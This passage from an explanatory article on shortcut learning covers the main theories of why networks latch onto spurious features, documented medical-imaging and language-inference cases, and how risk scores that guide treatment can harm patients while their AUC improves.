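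On CelebA, adding a penalty for very confident outputs raised accuracy on blond men from 40 to 83 percent and lowered average accuracy from 94.6 to 91.6 percent. The penalty is meant to keep easily classified examples influential during training, so the result supports the explanation that models rely on shortcuts because these examples lose influence. However, the penalty might work for a different reason.

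They also discuss a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book with red arrows marking the best moves. Following the arrows removes every training error, so the network never learns chess. In their view, learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, and the problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess.

### Model size and memorisation

An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained on CelebA and Waterbirds. They weighted the training examples so that each group counted equally, a common way to protect small groups.

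On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 percent. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60 percent, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for the best model that fitted all the training data. Without the weighting, worst-group error was high at every size. The larger models' size therefore made the weighting ineffective, but was not the only reason they relied on shortcuts.

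According to the paper, training favours solutions that memorise fewer examples. In the calculation with 1,000 bird photographs, a model that uses the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, while a model that uses shape has to memorise 100. A small model cannot memorise many examples, so if the exceptions carry enough weight, it has to use shape. A large model can use the background and memorise the exceptions, but memorising them does not help it with new birds on the wrong background.

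Simulations supported this account. Larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority group was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the intended feature. When all groups were the same size, the larger models did best.

The explanation depends on the intended feature being noisy. If shape always predicted the label correctly and the network could detect it perfectly, the network could use shape without memorising any examples.

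### Cross-entropy and large margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a case in which the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and is as simple as the shortcut. Each example had 300 inputs. One was the correct label, +1 or −1. Another was the shortcut, which was +10 or −10 and whose sign matched the label 90 percent of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

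A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but it classified fewer than 40 percent of the test examples correctly when the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time. Its test accuracy did not rise above chance even after 50,000 training passes, although a weight on a single input would have solved the task.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training continues to increase the margins even after the model classifies every example correctly. Earlier work showed that for linear models that can separate the classes, this leads towards the max-margin solution. Up to scale, that solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

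A rough calculation shows why a model can reach those margins with smaller weights by using a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is wrong for only one of the 1,000 examples. Using the perfect feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.15 on the shortcut gives the other 999 examples a margin of about 1.5, because the shortcut's values are ten times larger. Very small weights spread over the 298 noise inputs can then correct the single exception. The sum of squares is now about 0.04, so the max-margin solution will rely mainly on the shortcut and misclassify nearly every new example in which the shortcut is wrong.

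Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut outweighs the perfect feature if exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut's values are large enough and there are enough noise inputs. The model doesn't have to be overparameterised, and in their experiment it had fewer weights than training examples. The max-margin result also helps explain why weighting fails in large models. According to the 2020 overparameterisation paper, a linear model that can separate the classes approaches the same solution with or without the weighting.

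Puli and colleagues argue that their experiment counts against the other explanations. Simplicity bias is a preference for simple features over complex ones, but both features in the experiment are linear. The experiment also violates an assumption of the theory of gradient starvation, yet the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed still works. Puli and colleagues think it works because it keeps the margins of all examples similar.

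Their own theorem has limits too. It covers only linear models, and the factor of ten assumes that the shortcut is easier to use. How much a network relies on shortcuts also depends on its training settings. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights shifted worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. More than one of the explanations may apply to the same network.

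### Why ordinary test scores hide shortcuts

Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so a background that matches the label in 95 percent of the training photographs will also match it in about 95 percent of the test photographs. When the background predicts the label better than shape does, the shortcut gets the higher test score. A developer who compares the two rules from the earlier calculation will see 95 percent for the background and 90 percent for shape, and will choose the background.

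When shape is fully reliable, a model that uses it properly will score higher than one that relies on the background, so the test can still help in choosing between them. But a single score does not show which kind of model a developer has. If a is the accuracy on matching backgrounds and b the accuracy on the others, then

overall accuracy = 0.95a + 0.05b

A model with an overall score of 97 percent could score 97 percent on both matching and non-matching backgrounds, or 99 percent on matching backgrounds and 59 percent on the others. Where half the backgrounds match, the first model would still score 97 percent, but the second would score 79. If the shortcut always matches the label, as with the stars and moons, the two rules give the same answer on every test example, so nobody can tell from the results which one the model learned.

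A developer who already suspects the background can label it in the test photographs and calculate b separately, but the exceptions may be too few for a reliable estimate. For this reason, half of each type of bird in the Waterbirds test set has the wrong background. This was possible because the images were being assembled for the dataset. The paper that introduced Waterbirds points out that more blond men could not be created for CelebA.

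### Scale and pretraining

A larger model will not stop using a shortcut that adds information, because the best possible predictor uses it too. The 2025 paper *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* measures a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as an image's background. It keeps the background, replaces the relevant part of the input, such as a boat, with an unrelated one, and calculates the covariance between the original label and the model's output. It extends this analysis from linear regression to overparameterised non-linear models. The paper finds that reliance on the shortcut can reduce test loss, so a larger model's lower loss is not evidence that it relies less on the background.

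Pretraining on other data could help if it made the intended feature easier to read. In the bird calculation, suppose pretraining raises the accuracy of the shape clue from 90 to 97 percent. Its log-odds become 3.48, more than the background's 2.94, so the best predictor now follows shape whenever the two clues conflict. The predictor's accuracy on birds with the wrong background jumps from 0 to 97 percent. The change is abrupt, because this accuracy would still be 0 if pretraining had raised the shape clue's accuracy to only 94 percent.

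Pretraining did not prevent the failures described in the 2019 paper. Its ResNet50 and BERT models were both pretrained. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using data in which words such as "never" and "nothing" often went with contradictions. BERT's accuracy was 82.5 percent on average and 65.7 percent on the worst group. Both models are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

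Larger datasets alone don't remove shortcuts either, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, because the same correlations can run through all the data, but they contain more exceptions. The theorem of Puli and colleagues requires the model to have more inputs than there are exceptions, by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the dataset. If the dataset grows and the model doesn't, this condition eventually fails, and memorising the exceptions becomes harder. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will then use the intended feature. Developers also tend to enlarge models and datasets together, which can leave models enough room to memorise the exceptions.

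## Documented cases of models using shortcuts

Ordinary test scores can hide a shortcut, so researchers who suspect one need other evidence. The most direct test is to change the suspected feature, leave the rest of the image or sentence alone, and see whether the model's output changes. Researchers can also test the model on data from another source, or compare cases with and without the feature, though those cases may also differ in other ways. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced an output, is weaker evidence. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study of networks that read medical images, points out that a network may focus on the correct region of an eye photograph and still use the wrong feature within it.

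### Ink and scale bars in photographs of moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affects a neural network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe. It had been trained on more than 120,000 images, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019).

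The test used 130 moles, of which 23 were melanomas and 107 were benign. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles as melanomas without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, the network flagged only 3. The average melanoma score of the benign moles rose from 0.16 without ink to 0.54 with it.

This is strong evidence, because the moles and their diagnoses stayed the same. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around the melanomas in the training images, which is plausible, though the experiment did not test it. If they are right, the ink showed that a doctor had found the mole suspicious. A doctor who marks a mole before photographing it may then get a second opinion that reflects her own suspicion.

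In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and colleagues superimposed scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture. With four of the bars, the share of benign moles that the network classified correctly fell to between 0 and 43.9 percent, with no significant change in the share of melanomas it detected. This intervention shows that the output depends on the bar, but not why. The network may have learned to associate rulers with melanomas, or it may respond erratically to a feature that was rare in its training images.

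### Recognising the hospital in a chest X-ray

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia, drawing on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

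| Trained on | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The other two were those of the single-hospital networks in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

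Pooling X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH hardly improved the network's ability to distinguish patients with pneumonia from those without it in the same hospital, despite an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set. Within each hospital, the pooled network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital alone. In the data, 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. As a result, roughly 90 percent of the positive X-rays in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, while about 80 percent of the negative ones came from NIH. A rule that ignores the images and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861 on that set.

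This works only if the network can recognise the hospital from the image. A network trained to do so correctly identified the source of 99.95 percent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network separated X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. The researchers later discovered that the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

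A model may be able to recognise a hospital without using that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether models used it, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
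|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network did as well on the Indiana X-rays as on the internal ones. When it did help, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is better evidence than the original drops because the experiment changed the training data while the Indiana X-rays and their labels stayed the same. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, again because there were only 39 cases.

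### COVID-19 detectors

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design with 408 images taken mostly from scientific publications and 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. They also built a second dataset, which they expected to be less confounded because both of its collections came from the same region of Spain.

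Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from that dataset and much worse on images from the other. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for networks trained on one dataset and from 0.992 to 0.76 for those trained on the other. Simpler models showed the same gap.

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find suspicious features and then altered those features by hand. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to almost 50 percent. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The swap had less effect on the X-ray of the patient with COVID-19, which still scored above 98 percent. In another patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where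 they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the score significantly, though it stayed below 1 percent.

The swap shows that the network used the markers, but figures from single images can't establish how much of its overall accuracy depended on them. The networks also responded to signs of the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders.

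A later audit, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. It found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive images in the Spanish dataset, where DeGrave and colleagues had found a large gap. The results are compatible because the audit tested for particular shortcuts, and because a collection that is sound by itself can become confounded when combined with negative images from elsewhere.

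### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In a large NIH dataset, many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines the errors of a network trained on this dataset. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases the network missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains throughout the test set.

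Four out of five pneumothorax cases had a chest drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for cases without. If all three figures used the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, so they probably rest on slightly different sets of images. Doctors most need to find the patients without drains, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

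The subgroups in this comparison differed in more than the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the labels were also more reliable for the images with drains, and patients with drains may have had larger and more visible pneumothoraces. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to X-rays with drains even among patients who had no pneumothorax, which is harder to explain by these other differences. A patient whose lung has just healed might still show traces of the condition, so the best test would be to add or remove a drain in the same image.

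### Knee X-rays and beer

In 2024 Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The X-rays came from a large American osteoarthritis study with several clinical centres. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on differences between sites, such as their X-ray equipment and markers. When the researchers tried to remove one of these clues, the networks used others, and the attempts were "only marginally successful".

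The group had shown elsewhere that X-rays contain such clues. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that identified, with over 95 percent accuracy, the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken.

Even a model with an excellent understanding of knees could predict beer drinking from X-rays better than chance, because diet varies with region, sex and age, and an X-ray contains information about all three. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article, therefore goes too far in saying that these predictions should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. The case is a good warning against treating a prediction as a discovery, in this instance that beer leaves a mark on the knee. But it is weaker evidence of which feature a network used than the ink or marker experiments, because it rests mainly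 on how implausible such a mark would be.

### Word cues in language tests

Shortcuts are at least as easy to find in text. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It was right for 67 percent of one dataset, SNLI, and 53 percent of another, MultiNLI, whereas guessing would be right about a third of the time. One reason is that workers often used a negation such as "nobody" when they had to write a contradiction.

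This proves that the datasets contained a shortcut, but not that models given both sentences use it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether they do, using sentence pairs for which a suspected rule gives the wrong answer. One such rule is that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its own words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, usually answered that it did. Their accuracy on pairs like this was mostly below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

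Difficult sentences are unlikely to explain accuracy that far below chance, because a model that simply couldn't handle them would do about as well as guessing. When McCoy and colleagues added similar pairs to the training data, the models improved greatly, which suggests that the original data had provided too little signal for them to learn the difference. The models in both studies are now outdated, but researchers still test newer systems as Gururangan and colleagues did, by removing information that the task is supposed to require.

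### Foundation models

Developers adapt foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on tools for detecting shortcuts, warns that a shortcut in a foundation model's internal representations can spread to every system built on that model.

Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue slides differently, which leaves a recognisable signature in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined which images ten publicly available models represented as similar. It compared two kinds of neighbour: images of the same type of tissue from a different hospital, and images of a different type from the same hospital. Only one model had more of the first kind, and only slightly more.

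A model may encode the hospital without harming its predictions, as the Mount Sinai results show for X-rays. But De Jong and colleagues also found that when cancers were misclassified, the wrong answers tended to match other cancers from the same hospital. This links the hospital signature to mistakes, though changing the stain on the same slide would be a more conclusive test.

*RoentMod* (2026) uses an image generator to add a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray while preserving the rest of the anatomy. It found that current networks, including foundation models, often raised their scores for diseases other than the one added. Some of this may be reasonable, since lung and heart diseases often occur together and one is evidence of another, but it is still a problem for a doctor who wants to know which of them the X-ray shows.

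Models that accept both text and images may answer questions about an image without using it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) reports that leading models, including GPT-5, often answered medical image questions correctly after researchers removed the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes models that reported detailed findings in medical images they had not been given. In its most extreme result, a model ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without access to any X-rays.

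Removing the image is an intervention, but it mostly tests the benchmark. If a question mentions a heavy smoker who has lost weight and is coughing blood, a good medical student might guess lung cancer without seeing the scan, and there is nothing objectionable about that. Choosing an answer because the wording of the options gives it away is an objectionable shortcut. In both cases, the benchmark score is a poor measure of how well a model reads images. Removing the image also doesn't show whether a model ignores an image that it does have. Researchers can test that by replacing the image with one that calls for a different answer.

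Averages can be misleading for medical vision-language models, as they are for older networks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that good average performance can conceal a collapse on particular diagnoses. Such a collapse need not involve a shortcut, but it is another reason to examine results for each diagnosis separately.

### Different patients or a shortcut?

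A model can do worse at a new hospital without having used a shortcut. Suppose it detects 90 percent of severe cases and 50 percent of mild ones, always by looking at the lungs. It will detect 82 percent of all cases at a hospital where 80 percent are severe, but only 58 percent at a hospital where 20 percent are severe.

Labels can also differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their software marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. The patients differed too. Most at Mount Sinai were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The three significant drops in performance are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by themselves, and the stronger evidence comes from the experiment with engineered pneumonia rates.

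DeGrave and colleagues tested one version of the objection. The positive images from publications probably showed visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal lungs. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap remained. Differences in severity could still explain part of the gap, but not the effect of swapping a marker.

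A shortcut can also work at a new hospital, which makes a good score there misleading. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either correlates with COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can score well at the new hospital by relying on it instead of on signs of the disease.

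Differences in case mix can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* avoids this by drawing the same combination of diagnoses and labels for every demographic group.

On these grounds, the evidence that a model used a particular shortcut ranks roughly as follows, strongest first.

| Case | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
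|---|---|---|
| Ink on moles | Same moles with and without ink | How the network learned it |
| COVID-19 markers | Markers swapped between X-rays | How much accuracy depended on them |
| Word overlap | Sentences for which the rule fails | Whether current models do the same |
| Hospital and pneumonia | Changed rates in the training data | Size of the effect outside |
| Pathology signatures | Errors that follow the hospital | Effect of changing only the stain |
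| Chest drains | Cases with and without drains | Severity and label quality |
| Beer and knees | Implausible prediction, known site clues | Which clues mattered |

### Harm to patients

None of these studies followed patients whose care depended on the model, so none shows that a shortcut injured anyone. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme with stored X-rays. The chest-drain network was a research model, and nobody proposed using knee X-rays to screen for beer drinking.

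The COVID-19 detectors came closer to clinical use. One of them, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research, according to Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", since hospitals normally relied on laboratory tests. He also said complete information about where the models had been deployed was unavailable.

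The melanoma network is the most worrying case because it was an approved product. If a clinic photographed moles after marking them, it would probably get more false alarms and perform more unnecessary operations. Winkler and colleagues measured false alarms on test images, and the number in clinics is unknown. A pneumothorax network could do more serious damage. If a hospital used its scores to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, patients who already had a drain would tend to move up the queue, and those with an untreated collapsed lung would wait longer.

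## Risk scores that decide who gets treated

A network that missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain would harm them through wrong predictions. A risk score can harm patients even when its predictions fit the records perfectly, if doctors respond to a low score by withdrawing the treatment that kept the risk low.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 (Cooper 1997). Hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later paper by some of the same researchers. The project's researchers wanted to predict each patient's probability of death, so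 that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home.

The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One rule it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

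The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the records. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have removed the care that kept their death rate low. A factory would make the same mistake if it stopped servicing vibrating machines because they rarely broke down, when regular servicing was the reason.

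The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on real patients, so no patient with asthma went home because of a network's score.

The researchers decided against the neural networks mainly because the networks might have learned patterns like the asthma one that nobody had noticed. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem itself, such as removing asthma from the inputs. But if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the researchers had no practical way to look inside it and check. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers inferred from the rule-learning program that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too, but nobody confirmed this.

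For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9 percent) died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect every curve. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843. In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but did not establish that they had.

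The intensive care explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how much it helped them. The North Carolina Medical Journal, introducing an interview with Caruana, credits earlier research with another explanation, that people with asthma were more likely to seek care as soon as they noticed symptoms. Selection may also have contributed, since everyone in the dataset was a hospital inpatient. If doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than they did other people, the inpatients with asthma would die less often even if intensive care made no difference.

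These explanations imply different risks for treating a patient with asthma at home. But the recorded death rate is not a good estimate of that risk under any of them, because the dataset contains no patients treated at home.

### Sodium, creatinine and treatment thresholds

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues measured these patterns in the same pneumonia records. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were 20 percent lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18 percent lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30 percent lower for those with a history of chest pain. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 11 percent has a risk of about 9 percent if the odds are 20 percent lower, and about 8 percent if they are 30 percent lower.

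The estimates hardly depended on the type of model, so the patterns come from the data rather than from one algorithm. But the paper reuses the records from the 1990s project, so it does not independently confirm the asthma finding.

Its newer evidence comes from intensive care at a single American hospital over three decades. Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre. The risk of death rises on either side of that range, but starts to fall again above 150. Patients above 155, a dangerously high level, died less often than patients at 145.

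Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, shows a similar pattern. In the most recent records, covering 76,540 hospitalisations, the risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply at severely raised levels.

Lengerich and colleagues argue that these curves reflect when doctors intervene. Guidelines often set treatment thresholds at round numbers. If doctors follow a threshold strictly and the treatment works, the risk of death drops suddenly at that number. If they follow it loosely, the drop spreads out and the curve has a hump.

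The hospital's treatment records support this. Patients received more water and electrolytes at the sodium level where the risk begins to fall, and the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This evidence is better than the evidence for asthma because it includes the treatment that is supposed to explain the pattern. Other explanations are still possible. For instance, some patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years and be more stable than patients whose kidneys have just begun to fail.

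The paper also suggests that more patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from dialysis, but the shape of the curve alone can't establish a treatment effect. The warning about prediction is better supported. Any accurate model of these records will rate severely high sodium as less dangerous than moderately high sodium, whatever the reason. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needs treatment most urgently would give some of the sickest patients lower priority. A system that treated the model's inputs as causes might even try to raise a patient's creatinine.

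### Harmful scores that become more accurate

If a hospital had sent asthma patients home, deaths among these supposedly low-risk patients might have exposed the mistake. In other cases, the harm a risk score causes makes the score look more accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the clinic wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the better prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

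Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour, and has treated everyone until now. The survival rates here are invented.

| | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Survival when the score decides | 70% (treated) | 20% (untreated) | 45% |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths, all among patients with fast tumours. The 500 people who still receive radiotherapy get its side effects and no extra chance of survival.

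Now suppose that the clinic checks the score's AUC, here the probability that a random survivor outscores a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. When a score has only two values, the AUC is the average of two proportions, the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of deaths with the lower one:

before the score: ½ × (350/550 + 300/450) = 0.65

after the score: ½ × (350/450 + 400/550) = 0.75

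The score distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better because the clinic has stopped helping the patients it expected to die. A manager who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the score had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two parts of the problem separately. A score f and a threshold λ together produce a policy, which is to treat the patients for whom f(x) is above λ. The pair is self-fulfilling if

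AUC(new policy) ≥ AUC(old policy)

and, when the outcome Y = 1 is a good one such as survival, it is harmful to the group with feature x if

P(Y = 1 | x) under the new policy < P(Y = 1 | x) under the old policy

Their theorem covers a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and an old policy that treated either everyone or no one. The new policy must treat only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients must stay the same. If Y = 1 is survival and the treatment never lowers survival in either group, every score that leads to such a policy is self-fulfilling, regardless of its accuracy on the old data. It is also harmful whenever it takes treatment away from a group that benefits.

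The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the clinic had treated nobody at first and then used the score to give radiotherapy to patients with the worse prognosis. Survival would rise from 45 to 55 percent, while the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65. A manager who required a high AUC might abandon a policy that was saving lives.

A rise or fall in AUC is therefore informative only if we also know the old and new policies. In the theorem's simple setting, the possibilities are as follows.

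| Old policy | Patients the new policy treats | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Better prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat everyone | Worse prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Better prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Worse prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |

Real clinics consider more than one feature, and their doctors seldom treated everyone or no one before they had a score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling scores appeared under fairly ordinary assumptions, including treatments that worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the problem could occur, but they don't measure how often it does in real clinics.

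The closest real practice cited is in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients likely to die soon. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether those patients would have benefited from more treatment, and doctors can't learn that from the scores.

### Calibration

A clinic that also checked calibration would notice the change. A score is calibrated if predicted survival rates match actual ones, so that, for example, 40 percent of patients with a score of 40 percent survive. The clinic's score was calibrated when everyone received radiotherapy. Afterwards, patients with fast tumours still scored 40 percent, but only 20 percent survived.

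You can't tell from a calibration error alone whether a policy is good. In the version where the clinic first treated nobody, patients with fast tumours have a predicted survival rate of 20 percent, but 40 percent survive once treated. The score is as badly calibrated as in the harmful case, but it underestimates survival instead of overestimating it. If nothing else has changed, the higher survival rate suggests that the policy helped.

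van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about scores that stay calibrated. If a score was calibrated on the old data, it will remain so under the new policy only if, in each group, either the treatment has not changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a score with good calibration both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions.

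That conclusion is too strong when a treatment has side effects or is expensive. Suppose the clinic starts by treating everyone and then uses the score to reserve radiotherapy for patients with the worse prognosis. Survival stays at 70 percent for slow tumours and 40 percent for fast ones, so the score stays calibrated. But 500 people avoid a treatment that would not have helped them, as the clinic intended. The theorem shows that such a score has not changed survival, but it does not account for side effects or expense.

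### Learning from outcomes that the score influenced

A self-fulfilling score also makes the mistake harder to discover. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Without the machine, their survival may worsen. If the technology improves enough to save them, the hospital will not see this in its records, because none of these patients receive ECMO.

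A prediction can cause this problem even if it changes nobody's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from those that only change how it happens. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient because of a low score, but the patient would have died even with treatment. In the records, that death looks the same as the death of someone whom treatment would have saved.

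*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who were treated despite a poor prognosis. This could help if there are enough such patients. But doctors may have kept treating them because they looked stronger than their scores suggested. If so, their survival would exaggerate how much treatment could help others with a similar prognosis.

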